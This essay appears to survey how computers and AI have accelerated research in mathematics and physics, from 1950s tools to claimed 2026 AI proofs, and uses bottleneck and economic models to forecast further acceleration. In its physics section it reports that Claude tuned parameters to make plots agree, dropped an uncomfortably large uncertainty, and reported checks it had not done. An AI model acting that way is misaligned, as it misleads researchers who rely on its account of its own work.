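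Comparing calendar time exaggerates the gain, because dozens of agents worked at once. Flyspeck took about 130 hours a page, and at that rate 15,000 pages would take 1,000 person-years, about 15,000 times as long as 24 days. If fifty agents had run day and night for those 24 days, they would have worked 28,800 hours, or about 14 years at 2,000 hours a year, which reduces the factor to about 70. Even that is probably too high, because projects in 2026 could reuse far more existing work than Flyspeck could.

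The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also far longer than Flyspeck, with about 14 million lines of code compared with roughly half a million. Yang-Hui He reports that the proof takes a somewhat different route from Kevin Buzzard's, so Buzzard's team still has work to do.

In both proofs, AI sped up work that people could have divided among themselves, since they already had the theorems. But it is hard to imagine anyone paying for 1,000 person-years of that work. Formal proof has also become routine very quickly. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked that the Fermat proof "hardly caused a stir."

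### A physics paper in two weeks

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried to supervise Claude through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics as if it were a second-year graduate student. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced by a collision between electrons and positrons. The standard approximation breaks down at one value of this number.

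A simplified example shows how this can happen. The series

e^(−x) = 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …

is useful after two or three terms if x is small. At x = 2.5, the first three terms add up to 1.6, but the true value is 0.08. Physicists have to find a formula for the whole series at once, which they call resummation.

Schwartz first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then had three models draft a plan of 102 tasks and guided Claude through it using only written instructions. Claude produced a 20-page draft within three days, and the finished paper took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz says such a paper usually takes a year, so this one was about 26 times faster, close to the gain Stephen Watt got from REDUCE in the 1970s.

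Claude's errors differed from REDUCE's. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots agree, left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, and reported checks it had not done. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to find this mistake, but Claude corrected it after a short instruction. He also had other models check the work, and in a few places all three missed the same terms.

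A standard check that might take a student two weeks took Claude about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to do. The physicist's judgement was the bottleneck, as it was for Campbell and Hearn in 1970. Schwartz had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so Claude's contribution was to speed up the work.

Language models have also found formulas for scattering amplitudes, the quantities that the Parke–Taylor formula gives for gluons. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) counts these formulas among AI's contributions to physics.

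### From cap sets to thousands of open problems

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch system had an early success on an open problem about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A language model wrote programs for building cap sets, and an ordinary program scored the results. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, reports that this produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension.

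AlphaEvolve used a similar loop in 2025. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications by the standard method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

As in Plouffe's search for a formula for π, people supplied a precise question and a quick test. This approach suits problems with a table of records to beat. One table lists the largest known networks in which each dot has at most a given number of lines and any two dots are within a given number of steps. With limits of three lines and two steps, for example, the largest network has ten dots. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the table's 126 entries, although the records from earlier years are incomplete.

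In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had been given, or about 9%. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In a separate collection of 49 open problems, ten had solutions by the autumn, five from AI alone and five from people working with AI. These figures are useful because they include the failures, which hardly anyone counted for the older tools.

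### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

uₜ + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. A further condition is that the fluid can't be compressed. The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can make speeds change more and more sharply from place to place. Viscosity smooths out these changes. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

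Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to construct a blowup. Tao (2026) explained in a post on 8 September that the method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a larger flow, which amplifies them until they dominate. The process then repeats with still smaller ripples. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had extended this method with substantial help from AI. They proved blowup for several fluid equations with a smooth outside force, including the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

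The same day, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. It also involved a smooth external force, which the prize problem allows. Up to 10,000 agents had worked on it. According to Live Science, Buckmaster thinks OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. It is unclear how much of the method came from the agents.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one that experts had expected to work:

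1. Use numerical simulation to find a flow that almost repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. If each repetition is half the size of the last, the speeds double and the time needed falls to a quarter. Infinitely many repetitions then take only 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times as long as the first.
2. Prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. In the same way, 1.41² is below 2 and 1.42² is above it, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between them.

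Tucker had similarly turned computed solutions of Lorenz's equations into a theorem. Lean checked a formal proof of the new result. People had posed the problem and had a good idea of how to solve it, so they would probably have reached the result later without the AI.

### Two results about computation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem SAT solvers tackle when each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the hypothesis was that the time must still grow as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power n.

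In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the central algorithm without human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, but the algorithm is not necessarily faster on problems of ordinary size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

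In November the two companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain formulas are to calculate. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, known methods calculate the determinant in about n³ steps. The new theorem is that no fixed power of n is enough for the permanent if the only steps are additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

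A search through cases could not have settled this question, because the theorem covers every possible method of calculation and tables of every size.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann used the zeta function to study how many primes there are below a given number:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, and the function has a standard extension to values of s for which this sum has no finite total. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½.

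The hypothesis can also be stated in terms of whole numbers. Let L(x) be the smallest positive number divisible by every whole number from 1 to x. The hypothesis is true if and only if ln L(x) differs from x by at most √x · (ln x)² for every x ≥ 3. For example, L(10) is 2,520, so ln L(10) is about 7.8, and ln L(100) is about 94.0.

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude found a partial result about the zeros but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product. The paper lists Claude as its author, and two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, take responsibility for communicating it.

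On 20 November Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude. The statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they found it. Mathematicians had proved a similar hypothesis long before for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of it limits the number of solutions N of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, m times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

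mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

The polynomial (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 and two distinct zeros, each repeated three times. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. This led to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed studying primes up to X by applying about √X of these lifts in a chain, with each lift standing in for one repeated zero. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He works for the company that makes Claude, but he also claims some of the central ideas for himself.

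The proof had no readable version, only 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Others could still check it quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement that all 175,187 files compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

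- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had written and examined it long before, as part of the shared library.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in the library, according to two comparison programs.
- Several proof checkers accept every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

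Twelve referees had spent four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture without being able to certify it.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of AI. It is still a draft and depends on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a per cent of the original length.

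People had looked for a proof for 167 years, and none has been found without AI, so for now the AI counts as enabling. But the problem differs from the four-colour theorem, whose proof nobody could have checked by hand. The shortened proof in this case has about a seventh as many lines as Flyspeck, so people could have written it if they had thought of the ideas.

### Counting discoveries

Famous results do not show whether discovery as a whole has accelerated. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes of pace across many fields. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in optimization, which here mostly means making programs and algorithms more efficient.

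| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws reported in the web browser Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers a month on a preprint server | 368 on average | 743 in July |
| Best proved exponent for multiplying large tables of numbers | 2.371339 | No change |

The number of flaws that attackers use has risen much less. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries either, so METR also checked old lists of unsolved problems. It found only three that AI had helped solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

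The lists have changed considerably since then:

| List | Solved by August 2026 | Solved by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems (7) | 1 | Also Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis |
| Smale's problems (18) | 5, one with AI | Also Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and linear programming |
| Hilbert's problems (28 parts) | 12, none with AI | Also the Riemann hypothesis |

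Smale had asked for a method of solving linear programs, like those in Hales's proof, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and inequalities, not on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, reported in November that OpenAI had released an AI solution to the problem.

Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the prize's first 26 years, and AI helped solve two more in less than eleven weeks. But the lists overlap, and companies chose these problems because they are famous, so the lists probably exaggerate how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving.

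METR found the slow progress in optimization puzzling because AI systems often do well when researchers try them on such problems. It suggested that people may have spent more money looking for software flaws, or that AI companies may be keeping their own improvements secret.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they argue that the real aim of mathematics is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

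On 3 September, Tao (2026) had given the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations of fluids work, so a solution would change little for them. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the methods they would develop while trying to solve it, and Tao feared that an AI-generated answer would spoil it for that purpose.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He places AI in the same tradition as symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. He also points out that many human proofs are too long for one person to absorb, and that groups of mathematicians can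 work together to interpret what AI produces.

The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. Researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, whereas the four-colour theorem still has no short proof after fifty years. Soon after an AI system disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, the mathematician Will Sawin found a better argument. But few people will study 372 results as closely as they study the Riemann proof, and Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that mathematicians may leave a subject once they think its main problems are solved.

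Competition also affects how people publish. Computational Complexity describes researchers using a Lean proof as a timestamp to claim a theorem before they can explain it. Tao says that Alpöge and Buckmaster had to release their September results much earlier than they had planned.

### What is new about the AI systems

The older tools followed methods that people gave them. AI systems can also help to find the method and write the proof.

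| Result | Question | Method | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Guthrie | Appel and Haken, building on Kempe and Heesch | People, then other programs |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | Robbins | Winker's simplification and McCune's search program | People |
| Schwartz's paper | Schwartz | Known methods, planned by AI and corrected by Schwartz | Schwartz |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, 2026 | Existing problem | A route experts expected, with heavy use of AI | Lean |
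| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and other checkers |

AI systems differ from the earlier tools partly in degree. Appel and Haken's program combined their tricks in ways that surprised them, and EQP found the steps of the Robbins proof itself. But each of those programs could work only on the problem or type of problem it was built for, whereas the same language model can work on number theory, fluids and computer code. It can also bring in methods from another subject. The AI system that disproved Erdős's conjecture used algebraic number theory, which specialists in that kind of problem did not normally use.

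Like the older tools, AI systems depend on easy, reliable checks. Their greatest successes have come in mathematics, where Lean can reject a wrong proof. Schwartz had no such program for his physics paper, so he had to check every step himself.

People also still supply most of the important questions. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the "Birch Test", named after Bryan Birch, for conjectures made by AI. To pass, a conjecture must come from the AI without human steering, be stated precisely, and be interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He says no major conjecture has passed so far. He and three colleagues came close when they used machine learning to find an unexpected pattern in elliptic curves, which they called murmurations, but they had guided the search.

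Shalyt and colleagues see the same gap in physics. They divide discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and list AI examples of the first two but none of the third. They also point out that some of the most successful recent systems, such as AlphaFold, make accurate predictions without producing a formula or an explanation.

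## Using the history to forecast how far AI will speed up research

Getting a base rate from this history requires choosing cases, labeling them and deciding what date to count from. The table lists and labels sixteen well-documented results, all older than the AI systems of the 2020s. Each count starts in the year researchers first had a working program of the same general kind, even if it was too weak to produce the result. That year is 1952, when MANIAC first ran, for early numerical work; 1963 for computer algebra; and 1965 for proofs that check long lists of cases.

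| Result | Reachable by hand? | Sought beforehand? | Explained without a computer? | Years from usable tool to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near return of the vibrating string | Yes | No | Yes | 1 (1952–1953) |
| Freezing of hard spheres | No | Yes | Yes | 5 (1952–1957) |
| Lorenz's growing errors | Yes | No | Yes | 9 (1952–1961) |
| Solitons | Yes | No | Yes | 13 (1952–1965) |
| Theory of the Moon, seventh order | Yes | Yes | Yes, in advance | 7 (1963–1970) |
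| Corrected Lamb shift | Yes | Yes | No | 7 (1963–1970) |
| Three-loop term in the electron's magnetism | No | Yes | No | 9 (1963–1972) |
| Four-colour theorem | No | Yes | No | 11 (1965–1976) |
| Consistency of supergravity | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 (1963–1976) |
| Two-loop infinity in gravity | No | Yes | Yes | 22 (1963–1985) |
| Disproof of the Mertens conjecture | No | Yes | No | 27 (1958–1985) |
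| Robbins problem | No | Yes | Yes | 40 (1956–1996) |
| Kepler conjecture | No | Yes | No | 33 (1965–1998) |
| Merger of two black holes | No | Yes | No | 41 (1964–2005) |
| Black holes that leave their galaxies | Yes | No | Yes | 2 (2005–2007) |
| Mass of the proton | No | Yes | No | 29 (1979–2008) |

Thirteen of the sixteen cases count as enabling, a base rate of 81%. Nine of them could not have been done by hand, and in the other four nobody was looking for what the computer showed. The remaining three cases, the theory of the Moon, the Lamb shift and supergravity, were speed-ups.

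The rate falls quickly under stricter definitions. Excluding surprises where a patient person could have done the work leaves nine cases, or 56%. Requiring that nobody has since explained the result without a computer leaves six, or 38%. No result in the table was both unsought and out of reach by hand, so requiring both leaves none. Some of the labels are also doubtful, and changing one can move a percentage by six points. A lucky person might have found the Robbins proof, and it is generous to say that the simpler derivation of 2017 explains the infinity in gravity.

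The choice of cases probably matters more than the labels, because these are the famous successes. If there were three forgotten cases for each famous one, and the tools in those only saved time, the enabling share would fall to 13 in 64, or 20%. Nobody knows how many forgotten cases there were. The cases also overlap, since work on the string puzzle led to solitons, and the programs for mergers led to the recoiling black holes. OpenAI's run through thousands of open problems includes the failures, but it covers only one model in one subject.

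In the last column, the median wait was 27 years for the nine results out of reach by hand and seven years for the other seven. AI looks much faster if its wait is counted from FunSearch in 2023, which gives three years for the Riemann hypothesis. But the wait for the Robbins problem is counted from the theorem-proving work of 1956, and by that rule the Riemann hypothesis took 70 years. Both starting points are defensible, so this column is weak evidence about AI.

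### The bottleneck formula

The table shows what kind of help the tools gave, but not how much faster research went. For that we need to know how much of the work a tool affects. Suppose a project takes one year, and a tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p years, and the faster part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

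Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors.

Hearn's comparison for REDUCE, about 1,040 working hours against a quarter of an hour, makes s about 4,160. If algebra is 60% of a project, an invented but plausible figure, the total speed-up is

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4,160) ≈ 2.5

An infinitely fast program would give the same answer to two digits, and one only ten times as fast as a person would give 2.2.

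| Share of work sped up (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 4,160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 98 |

The formula also gives the minimum share of the work that a tool affected. If a whole project went k times faster, the tool must have affected at least 1 − 1/k of the work. That share is at least 97% for Stephen Watt's thirtyfold gain from REDUCE, 86% for the sevenfold gain by Deprit's group, and 8% for the 9% gain from Kinect.

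### The economists' version

Economists have a more general formula for an output that depends on many tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to model the American economy. With only two groups of tasks, it is

Y = [(1 − p)·A^((σ−1)/σ) + p·B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, A is the output of the tasks that people still do, and B is the output of the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks complement each other, just as extra wheels don't help a car factory that has run out of engines. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links".

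Now let σ be one half. Then (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and so is σ/(σ − 1). If A stays at 1 and B rises to s, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

which is the bottleneck formula again. The two versions rest on different assumptions, however. In the economists' version with σ at one half, each task keeps the same amount of effort. In the version about time, a researcher who finishes the algebra early moves on to the remaining work, and the parts of a project have to stay in fixed proportions. Kwa, of METR, applied this second kind of reasoning to Anthropic's programmers. If half their time originally went on things other than code, and useful output needs both, then faster coding can at most double it.

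The choice of one half for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters a great deal. If a tool does 60% of the tasks infinitely fast, output rises by a factor of 1.26 when σ is 0.2, 2.5 when it is 0.5, and 39 when it is 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, output rises without limit. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour in production generally. Nobody seems to have measured σ for the tasks inside a research project.

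With weak links, even large advances in AI produce slow growth at first. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Balsinde (2026), summarizing their work in *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives a simpler example in which making every current software task infinitely productive would raise national output by only about 2%. The bottleneck formula gives the same result when p is 2%.

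These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks industries had already automated, and they warn that improving this step could change the results. In their January draft, they estimated that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, but they lowered this to at least three in a later version. Their model also allows explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task, although that growth takes decades to arrive.

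### When the list of tasks changes

Both versions of the formula start from a fixed list of tasks, which seriously limits their use for tools that enable new work. In 1952 no physicist was calculating the motion of 32 masses by hand, so the share of time spent on such work was zero, and the formula would have predicted no speedup from MANIAC. It misses all four surprises in the table for the same reason. It is also of little use for the calculation of the proton's mass, which nobody would have started without a computer.

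Jones and Tonetti recognize the problem. Every task in their model is something people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and progress consists of new ways to do it, from the ox to the tractor. They say a new task could easily reduce output in a model with weak links, because it adds another link that can fail. Research has also gained new tasks, such as refereeing Hales's computer proof and finding the mistakes in Claude's physics.

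The same problem affects attempts to measure AI's help in hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a study of 41 programmers who work on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Language models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours of work on 8% of the days when someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. But some of this may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, in which case the hours saved are worth less than they appear. A reader of Redwood Research's blog similarly objected that measures of how much AI speeds up current work ignore that a company with AI does different work.

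At an event held by OpenAI, Tao compared the present to the early days of the car, when roads still suited people on horses. He expected more from designing new ways of working around AI than from fitting AI into old ones. The history mostly supports him. Physicists first used REDUCE and Schoonschip for calculations they already did, and the programs had their largest effects later, when Laporta and others designed methods that made sense only with a computer.

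### Slow adoption, weak links and work in parallel

The most cautious forecasters expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. The history of computer algebra fits their argument well. Physicists were still taking traces by hand in 1979, sixteen years after the program Schoonschip first ran. AI has spread faster, although unevenly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, and some researchers probably use one without mentioning it.

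Charles Jones puts less weight on slow adoption and more on the tasks that machines still can't do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but hasn't made its owner 100 million times as productive. Jones thinks AI could accelerate growth, but he expects large gains only once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

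Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to these weak links. But a forecaster could accept that AI will do every research task and still doubt that progress would accelerate without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, gives the reason. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and put the results together again. In Trammell's model,

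useful research effort = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers who can usefully work at once)

If a laboratory goes from 100 researchers to 10,000 but can coordinate only 1,000, its effort rises tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Standard models leave out this limit and assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

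Progress after full automation then depends on how fast methods of coordination improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, progress can explode as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough for steady growth, AI may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell expects a large jump in any case, because copies of a model can share code and results without years of training. He doesn't estimate where the ceiling is and says that hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring the group size at which the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

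The older cases show how much this ceiling varies. Delaunay's calculation and Alder and Wainwright's colliding spheres could not have used a hundred assistants. Flyspeck, however, divided easily among 22 people, and OpenAI could set thousands of agents to work on Navier–Stokes. Mathematics with formal proof may therefore be close to the best case for AI. A subject in which each experiment takes a month and depends on the previous experiment would gain much less from extra agents.

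### Forecasts of an explosion

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, used to be one of the more cautious forecasters. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

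Patel's main argument is that mathematics and AI research have different goals. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, whereas AI companies want models that work better and can use an improvement without a theory of why it works. An AI system that is good at well-defined problems but poor at inventing theories would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also thinks that much progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas. He mentions a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

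The argument depends on AI research having easy, reliable checks, as mathematics does. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's criticism that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that how well a model predicts unseen text is already a good measure, and that others could include how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answer is reasonable for the early stage of training, when the goal is to predict text, but less convincing for qualities such as judgement, which Wu has in mind. Unlike a wrong formula, which fails a quick test, a model that seems to have good judgement can fail much later.

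Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved in the same direction as Patel but not as far. In 2025 he told Patel that human-level AI was about three decades away. His median for full automation is now 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about the likelihood of a feedback loop in which better AI repeatedly finds better ways to use the same computers, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports a 10 to 20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

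Larger groups have given lower figures. Soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' hardly moved. The sample is tiny, and everyone answered before the 2026 results.

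### Measurements inside one company

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's own research Claude does, and presents this as a way for outsiders to follow the pace of development. It estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude study how much of each one AI did, and had a separate Claude model give the ratings. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it entirely by itself.

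A company's model was judging its own importance, so an outside measurement is useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

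By the bottleneck formula, if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of a doubling would have to come from the work on which Claude collaborates. If Claude made the work it leads ten times as fast, the 64% on which it collaborates one and a half times as fast, and the remaining 10% no faster, research overall would go 1.8 times as fast, which is what METR's figures imply for AI alone. These speeds are invented, but the example shows that both estimates can be right without a large gain on most tasks.

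Progress in AI also needs computing power, which faster researchers do not supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. A model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight times, and Anthropic's statements imply about forty. In the bottleneck formula, these figures correspond to speeding up similar shares of the work, 63%, 57% and 51% respectively. With shares that low, the pace could never triple, however fast the researchers became. Redwood Research thinks that a fortyfold gain in researchers' speed would much more than double the pace, so its guess must rest on a model that allows larger gains than the formula does.

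### Do the older tools belong in the same class?

All these calculations assume that people will keep doing some of the steps. If AI takes those over too, the older tools are the wrong basis for a forecast. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a July 2025 workshop held there, describes a disagreement between observers who expected fully automated AI research and others who saw only a mundane extension of existing software.

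Most improvements to the older tools raised s in the formula, the speed of the work that computers already did, and changed p, the share of the work they did, much less. Suppose a project is 60% algebra, 20% programming, 15% choosing a method and 5% choosing the question. A program that does the algebra instantly makes the project 2.5 times as fast. If it also does the programming, the project is 5 times as fast, and if it also chooses the method, 20 times. Choosing the method is a quarter as much work as the algebra, but automating it last quadruples the project's speed. The record of tools that did only the algebra therefore gives little idea of how much a tool that does more would speed up research.

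Some AI systems have already done the kind of work that Campbell and Hearn left to the physicist at the console, and that Winker did for the Robbins problem. An Anthropic model found the main algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, and Claude proposed the chain of operations at the centre of the Riemann proof. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The older tools are therefore a poor guide to how far and how fast AI will go in mathematics with formal proof.

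Past tools remain a better guide to other parts of research. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques. The autumn's results weakened that point, although the Riemann proof also began from methods that worked in other settings, as many human proofs do. AI has changed the choice of questions less. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies, correctly, that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability, but someone had already posed the problem. In physics, Schwartz found that people still have to do much of the checking.

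People have also made this objection before. Simon and Newell, in their forecast, and Hearn, in his hope for an automated physicist, expected machines to take over judgement far sooner than they did. Hales's estimate for Flyspeck, a long job with a known method, was about right. But two failed forecasts are weak evidence, and both were about timing. Anyone who relied on them at the start of 2026 to rule out an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been proved wrong by November.

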